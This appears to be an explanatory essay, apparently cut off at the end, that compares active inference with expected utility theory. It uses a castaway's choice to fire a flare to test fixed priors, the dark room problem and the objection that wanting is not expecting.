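# Active inference versus expected utility maximisation: planning for a rescue one does not expect

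## A castaway's choice, expected utility and free energy

Active inference is a theory of how living things perceive, learn and act. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed it with many colleagues over the past two decades. In this theory, an organism has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and it both perceives and acts to keep what it senses in line with what the model makes probable. Expected utility theory is older and is the standard account of rational choice among philosophers and economists. In it, an agent's beliefs are probabilities and its wishes are utilities, and the agent picks the act with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

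Expected utility theory and active inference both apply to an agent that must act without knowing what the outcome will be. In expected utility theory, a goal is something the agent values, while in much of the writing on active inference it is something the agent expects. This difference is hard to see in people who expect to get what they want, but it becomes visible when someone wants something and works for it without believing it will happen.

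### The lifeboat

A hungry castaway sits in a lifeboat with a flare and believes that a ship is near with probability 0.125. If a ship is near, firing the flare brings rescue and a meal with probability 0.8, while drifting brings them with probability 0.16, since a lookout might spot the boat anyway. If no ship is near, the castaway gets no food either way.

| Act | Chance of a meal if a ship is near (0.125) | Chance of a meal if none is (0.875) | Overall chance of a meal |
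|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Drift | 0.16 | 0 | 0.02 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility. Give eating a utility of 1 and staying hungry a utility of 0. Signalling then scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10, and drifting scores 0.02. The castaway should fire the flare.

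After firing the flare, the castaway still expects to stay hungry, with probability 0.90. Signalling can still be the right choice, because the formula compares acts with one another and doesn't require the good outcome to be more likely than the bad one under any of them. Signalling makes a meal five times as likely as drifting does, however small the chance of a ship, as long as it isn't zero. If firing the flare also did some harm, such as burning the castaway's hand, signalling would remain right as long as the harm came to less than 0.08 on a scale where the meal is worth 1.

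Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" means. Evidential decision theorists use ordinary conditional probability, so they can rate an act higher merely because it is evidence of a good outcome, even one it doesn't cause. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. Both approaches give 0.10 and 0.02 in the lifeboat case, because firing a flare neither causes a ship to be there already nor indicates that one is.

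### Where the utilities come from

The numbers 1 and 0 look arbitrary, and up to a point they are. How far is a matter of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They started from preferences among lotteries, a lottery being any set of prizes with a probability attached to each. Firing the flare is a lottery with a 0.10 chance of a meal. Their result needs four conditions, in the usual modern statement:

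- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- The agent's preferences do not run in a circle.
- If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was.

For any agent who meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. In *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski calls this "best-average-case decision making".

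The theorem also fixes the utilities except for their scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which option is preferred. If eating is worth 15 and hunger 5, signalling still scores higher, at 6 against 5.2 for drifting.

With three or more outcomes, the best choice can depend on the spacing between their utilities as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rain has probability 0.6 and a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. If walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking it has an expected utility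 of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Preferences among lotteries determine the spacing. If a full meal has utility 1 and no food 0, and the castaway has no preference between a half ration for certain and a 0.6 chance of a full meal, the half ration has utility 0.6.

The lifeboat case has only two outcomes, so it doesn't matter how far apart their utilities are. The flare maximises expected utility under any utility function that ranks eating above hunger. This makes the case a useful test, because a slight error about the castaway's preferences couldn't explain a theory's wrong answer.

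The theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it leaves open whether these are real features of the castaway's mind. Concluding that an agent has them requires a further premise, which the encyclopedia calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject this premise, pointing out that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility. Their objection matters to someone asking whether a theory captures the castaway's state of mind, but not to an economist who only wants to predict choices.

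### Free energy and smoke on the horizon

Active inference begins with perception. Suppose the castaway looks up and sees a smudge of smoke. How likely is a ship now?

The castaway's generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define it as a joint probability with two factors:

$$P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,P(s)$$

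Here $s$ is the hidden state (ship or no ship) and $o$ is the observation. The prior $P(s)$ assigns a ship probability 0.125. For the likelihood $P(o \mid s)$, suppose the castaway sees smoke with probability 0.7 if a ship is nearby, and mistakes haze for smoke with probability 0.1 if there is no ship. The probability that there is a ship and the castaway sees smoke is 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.0875. The probability that there is no ship and the castaway reports smoke is 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875. The total probability of a smoke observation is 0.175, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a ship given that observation is 0.0875 / 0.175 = 0.5.

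The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under a stated distribution. Under this generative model, the smoke has a surprise of −ln 0.175, or about 1.743 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Surprise in this technical sense has little to do with being startled. *The Problems with Prediction* borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a magician smuggles an elephant onto the stage. Such things are fairly probable at a magic show, so the technical surprise is low even if the audience is startled.

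With two hidden states, Bayes' rule takes a moment. With the enormous number of states in any realistic model, adding up the total probability of an observation becomes impractical. The way round is to try out a belief $Q(s)$ and give it a score that does not require that total. The score is the variational free energy:

$$F = \sum_s Q(s)\,\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)}$$

Since $P(o,s)$ equals $P(s \mid o)\,P(o)$, the logarithm splits in two:

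$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trial belief from the correct Bayesian answer. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}[Q\|P] = \sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise. Free energy is therefore never less than surprise, and equals it only when the trial belief is exactly right. Here are four beliefs the castaway might form on seeing the smoke.

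| Probability the castaway gives to a ship | KL divergence from the Bayesian answer | Surprise of the smoke | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (ignores the smoke) | 0.316 | 1.743 | 2.059 |
| 0.30 | 0.082 | 1.743 | 1.825 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.743 | 1.743 |
| 0.90 (hopes for the best) | 0.368 | 1.743 | 2.111 |

The hopeful castaway does worse than the one who ignored the smoke, so minimising free energy does not justify optimism in perception. Gershman (2019) shows in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that minimising free energy is the same as Bayesian inference if the search covers every possible belief. Practical versions make systematic errors because they search a smaller family of beliefs, such as those that treat each unknown as independent of the rest.

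In *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that any method that comes close to the Bayesian answer makes free energy low, whether or not it calculates free energy. So "the brain minimises free energy" can be a bold claim about the brain's algorithm, or only the milder claim that perception is roughly Bayesian.

The surprise column in the table stays the same because the smoke is already there. Revising one's beliefs about it can only close the gap between free energy and surprise, whereas acting can change the next observation. Schwarz illustrates the simplest version of the idea with a person whose internal model gives a high probability to eating a slice of pizza, but who senses no slice. The person can reduce surprise by revising the model or by taking a slice.

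Under the castaway's forecast after firing the flare, continued hunger has a surprise of 0.11 nats and a meal has a surprise of 2.30 nats. The castaway wants the more surprising outcome, which is the root of the critics' objection to the theory. Friston and colleagues now score courses of action by a further quantity, expected free energy, which includes a separate distribution for preferred outcomes. How surprising an outcome is therefore depends on whether it is measured under the forecast or the preference distribution.

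(The 0.125 in the lifeboat case is the castaway's probability before any smoke appears. After the smoke, signalling would give a 0.40 chance of a meal and drifting 0.08.)

### Three theories with one vocabulary

People use "free energy principle", "predictive processing" and "active inference" almost interchangeably, and Friston has sometimes added to the confusion. In a 2018 interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schwarz's post, he said that his group had started calling the free energy principle "active inference". The three terms refer to different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

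The free energy principle is a claim about every system that maintains itself, including bacteria. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) says its central postulate is that one can interpret any self-organising system as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference on its environment. The postulate concerns how one may describe a system, and its defenders do not present it as an ordinary hypothesis. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist simulate a particular throw of a ball but does not explain how to throw one. Researchers get a falsifiable theory only when they commit to a specific generative model.

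Critics accept the same logic but judge the principle more harshly. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it a tautology and reports finding no claim about the brain's algorithms that it made easier to discuss. Byrnes also complains that the literature blurs two kinds of prediction. A thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature only in the sense that it acts to maintain one, whereas a weather computer produces a signal designed to match a future signal. The castaway's 0.90 for hunger is a prediction of the second kind. On both the critics' and the proponents' accounts, the principle alone is not enough to deduce whether the castaway fires the flare.

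Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, describe predictive processing as a family of theories in which the brain and body implement a layered predictive model of the environment and work to reduce its errors. The best-specified of these theories is predictive coding, in which higher layers of the brain send predictions down and lower layers send errors back up. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the formal link to free energy dates from 2003, when approximate inference on a free energy function was found to yield predictive coding's error terms. The link depends on extra assumptions, any or all of which one can doubt while accepting the free energy principle. Gershman's list of them includes a hierarchical model, bell-shaped beliefs that treat the unknowns as independent, and a particular way of approximating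 and then descending the free energy.

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) notes that traditional predictive coding settles on a single best estimate of the hidden state, while variational methods aim at the whole distribution. Before the smoke, the castaway's best estimate is that there is no ship, which would make firing the flare pointless. The only reason to fire it is the 0.125 probability that there is a ship, which a single best estimate leaves out.

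Active inference covers action as well as perception, so if any of the three theories should explain the flare, it is this one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) counts it, alongside predictive coding, as one of the two main process theories developed from the principle, meaning theories of how something actually works. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) calls it a corollary of the principle, close to predictive processing but not equivalent to it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* describes it as falsifiable, citing recent attempts to distinguish it from rival theories of cognition.

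### What "representing" a rescue plan could mean

Whether active inference can represent rescue planning is really at least three questions, and a model that passes on one can still fail on another.

One test of a model is whether it chooses the right act. A model passes if it ranks signalling above drifting and still ranks them correctly when the facts change. The second condition is needed because a model could otherwise pass just because someone had written "signal" into it by hand. Suppose the flare is faulty and likely to set fire to the boat, so firing it brings rescue with a probability of only 0.1 even when a ship is near. Signalling now gives a 0.0125 chance of a meal and drifting still gives 0.02, so the model should switch to drifting.

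A stricter requirement is that the model hold the belief and the wish as distinct states. Everyday explanations treat them as distinct. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a rat that pulls a lever because it believes food will follow and because it desires food. Philosophers call this picture Humean, after David Hume. As Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, a belief that does not match the world ought to change, whereas a desire that does not match the world moves the agent to change the world. They quote David Lewis on how loosely the two connect: "Any values can go with any credences."

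The castaway's belief and desire can each change without the other. Smoke raises the probability of a ship from 0.125 to 0.5 but does not change the wish for food. Finding a forgotten tin of biscuits under the seat would remove the wish without changing the probability of a ship. A model might choose the right act every time and still have no pair of states that behaved like this, for the same reason that the Reality Condition does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The labels in the equations do not settle whether a model has such states either. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) consider the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire, and they conclude that the conflict with everyday psychology is only apparent.

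Expected utility theory explains the castaway's choice by assuming a wish to be rescued. The theorem starts from preferences, so it can hardly explain them. Some advocates of active inference think they can explain the choice without assuming the wish. Sajid and colleagues object that explanations by reward are circular, since a person is said to go to the café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee counts as rewarding because the person goes to the café. They would replace reward with the creature's prior beliefs about the outcomes it prefers.

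This may rename the wish rather than remove it. If someone reaches for pizza because their brain already "hallucinates" eating it, Schwarz asks, where does the hallucination come from, and why are such hallucinations mostly of pleasant and useful things? Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is a pure, underived desire to eat and serves the body's energy balance. If Matthen is right, biology can explain why castaways have the wish, but an explanation of why this castaway fired the flare still starts from it. A theorist who writes "expects food" instead of "wants food" needs a source for the expectation. It cannot come from the castaway's forecast, which gives a meal a probability of 0.10.

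## Goals as expectations that evidence does not revise

Defenders of active inference trace the expectation of food to the body. In their view, evolution gave animals expectations about their own condition, such as being fed and warm, and contrary evidence does not revise them. A cold animal that cannot stop expecting to be warm can remove the mismatch only by getting warm. Such an expectation is usually called a fixed prior, and on this view, to want something is to have a fixed prior that it will happen.

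### The case for doing without desire

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to show that an agent can pursue a goal without any notion of reward. They used a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to park at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. The usual solution rewards the car for reaching the top and works out how valuable each position is as a step towards it.

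Friston and colleagues gave their simulated car an expectation instead. With its engine off, the car spent 16 trials in an altered landscape whose forces carried it to the parking place, and it learned how things move there. Then they restored the ordinary landscape, turned the engine on and stopped the learning. The car kept predicting the motion it had learned, and the engine worked to cancel any difference between predicted and sensed motion. The car backed up one hill, climbed the other and stayed there, even in a simulated wind.

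The program contains no reward, but the researchers still chose its goal. They designed the altered landscape by starting with a distribution of states that they wanted the car to occupy. In an animal, natural selection would have to supply that distribution. This substitution is fair because selection can favour animals that expect to be fed without anyone wanting that outcome.

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, go further and identify value with the log probability of an observation under the agent's model, or negative surprise. They criticise reward as circular, as Sajid and colleagues later did, and show that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. If expectations can reproduce all reward-seeking behaviour, we do not need reward to describe it, but we also cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two an animal has.

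Clark (2020) gives the philosophical version in *Beyond Desire?*, which describes desires as "webs of prior 'beliefs'" that shape predictions, some of which bring about actions. A single kind of state therefore serves as both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues explain Clark's proposal, a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted, and how strongly it moves the agent depends on how much weight the brain gives it. The proposal is attractive because it is economical. It treats a craving and a career plan as predictions over different stretches of time, and it uses the same process to correct errors in perception and to produce action.

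### How an expectation can warm a body

Suppose the castaway's body has cooled during the night. The brain's prior expectation of body temperature has a mean of 37 degrees, and the senses report 35. Each of these has a variance, which measures how far off it is likely to be. The precision is one divided by the variance, and the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{37/v_{\text{prior}} + 35/v_{\text{senses}}}{1/v_{\text{prior}} + 1/v_{\text{senses}}}$$

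If both variances are 1, the estimate is 36. If the prior variance is instead 0.01, the prior has a hundred times the weight of the reading, and the estimate is 36.98. That is almost 37, so nearly all of the two-degree difference between the brain's prediction and the sensory reading remains. Further thought cannot remove this difference, but shivering or finding a blanket can, because either raises the reading.

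However, a small variance does not make a prior fixed. If the brain treats the temperature as constant and updates in the ordinary Bayesian way, repeated sensory readings that average 35, with independent errors, will gradually move its estimate towards 35.

| Prior variance | Estimate after one reading of 35 | Estimate after 100 readings of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.00 | 35.02 |
| 0.01 | 36.98 | 36.00 |

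After a hundred readings the stubborn castaway has reached the estimate that the open-minded one formed after the first. A prior that is to keep driving action through a long cold night has to be exempt from this kind of learning, which is what Friston and colleagues arranged for the car by switching learning off. (The philosopher Colin Klein has built an objection on this exemption, since animals do learn new goals.)

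Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, also uses the example of body temperature in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview with Filan. Kulveit thinks "fixed prior" is an unfortunate term, because evidence normally updates a prior and this one basically never updates. Kulveit guesses that such priors originated because simple animals already had chemical control systems for temperature and food before they had elaborate brains. Evolution could then connect a general prediction system to a few of those older signals without writing every useful goal into the genes.

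The rest would come from learning. After enough cold days, a person comes to believe that they wear a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside. So they predict that they will pick up the sweater, and the prediction leads them to do it. In this way, a fixed prior about warmth can give rise to goals that genes don't specify.

But the sweater belief is also true. The person wears a sweater on most cold days, so an accurate forecast and a useful goal coincide. The castaway has no past rescues to learn from, and an accurate forecast would put the probability of a meal at 0.10.

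### Raising an arm by predicting it

The theory explains movement in the same way. To fire the flare, the castaway has to raise an arm from their lap. In active inference, the brain sends a prediction of the signals that the muscles and joints would give if the arm were already up, whereas on the usual view it sends the muscles a command. According to Junker and colleagues, the prediction triggers reflex arcs, the neural pathways behind reflexes, which contract the muscles until the actual signals match.

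The senses correctly indicate that the arm is down, and a brain that gave this evidence its normal weight would correct the prediction and leave the arm where it was. The brain therefore has to reduce the weight of the sensory evidence while the movement gets under way. If the predicted angle is 90 degrees, the sensed angle is 0 and both have equal precision, the estimate is 45 degrees. If the brain cuts the precision of the senses to a hundredth of the prediction's, the estimate is 89.1 degrees. Only the ratio of the two precisions matters, so discounting the evidence has the same effect on the estimate as making the prior more precise did in the temperature example.

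Friston and colleagues tested the effect of this ratio in the car by gradually lowering the precision of its learned expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth, building up more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it made small, repetitive movements at the bottom of the valley, and finally it stopped working against gravity. They compare this decline to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine, which is deficient in that disease, may encode the precision of expectations. The simulation shows that the mechanism can fail in a way that resembles the illness, but not that the illness has this cause.

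### The dark room, and a dull sea

In active inference, fixed priors also keep the agent from seeking out monotony. Kulveit grants that without them, an active inference system would by default just try to make its environment more predictable. This is the dark room problem. An agent that aims to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it will contradict a prediction of darkness and silence.

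The lifeboat shows how badly such an agent would choose. Let it measure surprise under its own accurate forecast. The average surprise it can look forward to is then the entropy of that forecast:

$$H = -\sum_o P(o)\,\ln P(o)$$

If we count only whether the castaway eats, the entropy is 0.098 nats for drifting and 0.325 nats for signalling. The agent drifts because near-certain hunger is less surprising than the outcome of signalling, and it does no better when the facts change.

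| Situation | Chance of a meal: signal / drift | Entropy in nats: signal / drift | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.325 / 0.098 | Drift |
| Ship in plain view | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.500 / 0.440 | Drift |
| Faulty flare | 0.0125 / 0.02 | 0.067 / 0.098 | Signal |

The agent ignores a ship it can see and fires the flare only when the flare is likely to set the boat on fire. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is, regardless of which outcome is likely.

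Friston has long known of the problem. The 2009 paper reports that friends and colleagues, on hearing the theory, invariably reply that they should then close their eyes or head for a dark room. The paper says they are right in one sense, and that this is a nice description of going to bed. But it says nobody can stay there for long, because they would soon become thirsty and their blood sugar would fall, and those are surprising states.

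In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply to the objection that an animal that minimises surprise should stay in a dark room, where there is little variety. Their central point is that surprise depends on the animal's model as well as its sensations, so a dark room is surprising only to an animal whose model makes it improbable. Cave animals have evolved to expect darkness and can stay, but an animal that expects a rich environment finds the room surprising and leaves.

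Thornton, the information theorist of the three, raises a dilemma. If surprise is measured by raw frequencies of sensation, the theory predicts that everyone will go to the dark room. If theorists may assume whatever model fits the animal, the theory looks true by definition. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it with natural selection, where the animals that exist are the ones fit to exist. That defends the principle as a description of living things, but explaining the castaway's act still requires a specific model.

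Suppose the castaway has a fixed prior probability of 0.99 for a meal. Under that prior, hunger has a surprise of 4.61 nats and a meal only 0.01. Average surprise is 4.15 nats for signalling and 4.51 for drifting, so the castaway fires the flare. But the 0.99 determines only how surprising each outcome would be. The calculation also needs a separate probability for the same meal, 0.10 for signalling and 0.02 for drifting, to determine how often each outcome would happen.

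### Does "optimistic" already mean "desired"?

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark room problem in 2020, and two groups replied. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will be curious and will leave the room to learn. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark rely instead on fixed priors, saying that our models must be biased towards favourable outcomes. A body may go on expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation keeps the animal looking for food.

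Proponents' best evidence is the placebo effect. A confident expectation of relief changes responses to pain as far down as the spinal cord. Researchers can alter subjects' confidence separately, and the effect varies when they do. If people expect too much, though, they are quickly disappointed and the expectation loses its influence, so the optimism has to stay fairly realistic.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object to the word "optimistic". To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what one wants will happen. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist predicts a feast with friends. Judging whether a prediction is optimistic requires knowing what the person desires, so the appeal to optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

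Defining optimism by biological need would avoid the circularity, and this definition works for blood sugar. Sun and Firestone reply that ascetics are not bound by their evolved drives. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies every bodily need. An agent whose fixed priors concern only its body should want to stay there, yet few people would. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), written from a free-energy perspective, rejects the label "optimistic" because an agent heading for the dark room would also be "optimistically" expecting its characteristic state.

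Van de Cruys and colleagues wrote before the rejoinder, but their letter begins to answer it. They hold that goals gain precision from several sources, including habit and social learning, and that in a hunger striker an ideological expectation has temporarily gained more precision than bodily signals. On this account, the favoured prediction is selected by its history, so no prior desire has to select it. This is a real alternative to the belief–desire picture if someone can measure precision independently of behaviour. If the only sign that the striker's ideology outweighs the hunger is that the striker doesn't eat, "precision" is another name for the strength of a desire. Junker and colleagues add that if the agent adjusts its own precisions to suit its purposes, the purposes still need explaining.

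Sun and Firestone's second objection concerns predictions that people hope will turn out false. Someone going out for the evening predicts, from experience, that they will drink too much, so they bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink more, and friends who know of the prediction should encourage them. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one. A defender could say that the drinker is unaware of their real prediction, or that it has the form "I'll drink too much or I'll prevent it". Sun and Firestone think the first option implies extreme self-ignorance and the second allows a prediction to include almost any alternative.

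Van de Cruys and colleagues do allow some states to behave like beliefs and others like goals. They describe this as a "constant negotiation" that depends on the agent's confidence that its actions can bring the expected state about. For example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics discovers that she isn't and revises the expectation, so something like a goal becomes something like a belief. This is plausible for the child, but the rule gives the wrong result for the castaway. Confidence in reaching a meal is low whatever the castaway does, so the goal should weaken into a forecast of hunger and the castaway should not fire the flare.

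### Where one state is enough

The account works best for body temperature and reflexes. A healthy body is close to 37 degrees almost all the time, so the expectation is accurate as well as useful, and its target rarely needs to change. Correcting a deviation takes little knowledge, because a reflex can respond to the gap between the predicted and sensed signals without a plan for closing it. The brain can also use the same error-correcting machinery to perceive and to regulate.

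Planning also requires an accurate estimate of the body's current state. A castaway with one blanket has to decide whether to use it now or keep it dry for later in the night, and the right choice depends on how cold the body already is. An estimate fixed at 36.98°C keeps driving the castaway to get warm, but it is a poor basis for that decision. The sensory reading of 35°C is still present at a lower level of the system, where the brain discounts it. If the brain restores the reading to its full weight, the estimate becomes accurate but no longer drives action. The same estimate has to both track the temperature and motivate warming, and improving it for one purpose makes it worse for the other. Hunger at sea makes this conflict more serious, because the castaway's plan then depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of rescue.

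## The lifeboat objection, premise by premise

The castaway's accurate forecast gives a meal a probability of 0.10, while the fixed prior that is meant to get them moving gives it 0.99, or some other high number. Critics of active inference build an objection on this clash. It goes further than the dark room problem, because it lets the agent have a fixed prior and asks how that prior can coexist with an honest forecast. The argument has four premises:

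1. A reasonable castaway gives eating a low probability, even after firing the flare.
2. The castaway wants to eat, and this wish guides the plan.
3. According to the theory, to want an outcome is to expect it, that is, to give it a high probability.
4. One state cannot give the same outcome both a low and a high probability.

If wanting is expecting, a castaway who wants to eat gives eating a high probability. But a reasonable castaway gives it a low one. A single state can't do both, so the theory has to give up either the low probability, which makes the castaway unreasonable, or the high one, which leaves out the wish to eat.

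The argument also assumes that, under the theory, a single state must serve as both belief and desire. But Clark claims that belief and desire are one *kind* of state, and a brain could have two states of the same kind that disagree. Several of the replies depend on this distinction.

### Could a reasonable castaway expect to eat?

A defender could deny that a reasonable castaway has low expectations. William James argued that people can get evidence for some beliefs only if they already hold them, and Van de Cruys and colleagues cite him in support of optimistic predictions. A swimmer who is sure of reaching the shore may swim harder and get there. Confidence might likewise steady the castaway's hand, but it can't make a ship come near. Even if it made rescue certain whenever a ship is near, the chance of a meal would rise only from 0.10 to 0.125, and an expectation of 0.99 would still be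 almost eight times too high.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also point to research that links clinical depression with both greater realism and lower motivation. They take this to suggest that people give up some accuracy for motivation. But depression might lower motivation simply by weakening desire, so the link doesn't show that motivation comes from false beliefs.

They concede that this optimism is "not classically rational". Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who says that adaptive action on this view involves "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". So a theorist can reject the premise about low expectations only by accepting that the castaway acts because they are wrong about the world.

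### Acting for an improbable outcome

Someone who wanted to do without wishes could say that the castaway fires the flare because they expect to fire it. Yon and colleagues describe a similar explanation, in which a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. The castaway's expectation of firing the flare is accurate, since they are about to do it. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, sees this as an advantage of predicting acts rather than outcomes, because the agent can then represent both its problem and its progress correctly. But this account must still explain why the castaway expects to fire the flare rather than to drift. If the explanation is that they expect not to be hungry, it again relies on an inaccurate expectation.

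Yon and colleagues argue that clinicians need the distinction between belief and desire. Some people with an addiction expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases count against any theory in which people act only because they expect a good result. They are less of a problem for a theory in which people do what they expect themselves to do, since someone with an addiction may correctly predict that they will take the drug. The castaway is a harder case for that theory, because the only reason to fire a flare is that it might bring rescue, and firing one is neither a habit nor a compulsion.

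Ransom and colleagues (2020) raise a related problem about responding to improbable but serious dangers. Suppose an animal hears the grass rustle. The cause is probably the wind, but there is a 0.05 chance that it is a lion. Running away has a loss of 1, for the effort, and staying has a loss of 100 if there is a lion. The expected loss from staying is 5, so the animal should run, and running remains better as long as the probability of a lion is above 0.01. An animal that acted on its most probable hypothesis would stay. If its brain kept the whole distribution instead of a single best guess, it would have the 0.05 probability of a lion, but it would still need the loss of 100 to work out that it should run.

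Sun and Firestone observe that people who expect their favoured politician to lose don't start canvassing for the opponent. Many keep canvassing for their own candidate and, like the castaway, are working for something they don't expect.

### Is wanting the same as expecting?

Proponents have said plainly that wanting is expecting. Van de Cruys and colleagues see "no essential difference" between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, in a 2015 paper quoted by Yon and colleagues, define desired outcomes as those an agent believes in advance that it will obtain. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in a 2022 textbook, quoted by Junker and colleagues, that the theory replaces value with prior belief. They admit that this is "an apparently strange move" for readers used to keeping the two apart.

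Such expectations might come from what usually happens to creatures of the agent's kind, which is how Schwarz reconstructs Friston's theory. On this reading, animals of a given species spend most of their time in a narrow range of states, and action keeps each animal within that range. Schwarz objects that typical states need not be desirable. Many insects have thousands of offspring, and almost all of them die very young, but they don't try to die. Mating is often very rare, yet animals seek it out. By the same reasoning, even if most castaways in history had starved, the next one would not aim to starve.

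Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, makes a similar point with the male funnel-web spider, which spends nearly all its life in a den catching passing prey. Staying there is always less surprising than leaving, but no female will come to the den, so a male that never leaves has no offspring. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has answered dark room arguments by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spider's body is doing fine in the den, and that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same.

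Corals raise a different difficulty. Some release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once, and fertilisation depends on their neighbours doing so at the same time. A coral that gets the timing right never senses the result, so good timing can't make its later sensations less surprising. People can also want things they will never observe. A dying castaway might put a letter in a bottle because they want their family to read it, even though they know they will never find out whether anyone did.

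A defender could say that the coral population registers the result, because genes for good timing spread. Godfrey-Smith thinks this makes "prediction" a metaphor, and he credits Paul Griffiths with the point that the prediction then no longer constrains what any individual does. A defender could also stop appealing to what is typical and say that evolution gives animals whatever expectations promote survival and reproduction. That accounts for the insects and the spider, but it concedes that an animal may "expect" things that rarely happen.

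### Making the prediction conditional

A defender can weaken the claim to say that the castaway expects only that if they act well, they will eat. This resembles Clark's account of desires as predictions about what acting would bring. But in the lifeboat this conditional is usually false, because the best the castaway can do is fire the flare, and that brings a meal only one time in ten. The conditional becomes true if "acting well" means acting in whatever way leads to a meal. But it is just as true that if the castaway acts in whatever way leads to starvation, they will starve, so conditionals of this sort give the castaway no reason to choose one action over another.

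An accurate version would be that I eat with probability 0.10 if I signal and 0.02 if I drift. The castaway needs these probabilities, and expected utility theory uses them too, but they don't make a meal preferable to hunger. A castaway who acted to fulfil their most confident conditional prediction would drift, because "if I drift, I stay hungry" has a probability of 0.98.

In Clark's account, the castaway's brain predicts that it is already in the desired state, and the castaway acts to remove the resulting error. A conditional prediction would produce no such error, because being hungry now doesn't contradict "if I signal, I might eat". So the prediction either stays conditional and gives no reason to act, or drives action by contradicting the evidence.

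### Klein and the contaminated water

In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein argues that predictive theories can explain motivated action or the learning of new values, but not both. Junker and colleagues give the details. Suppose a thirsty person drinks because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To drive action, the prediction has to resist evidence. Otherwise, after a long spell of thirst without a drink, the person would stop predicting that they drink when thirsty. Now the person learns that the water is contaminated. They ought to revise the prediction at once, but they can't if it resists evidence.

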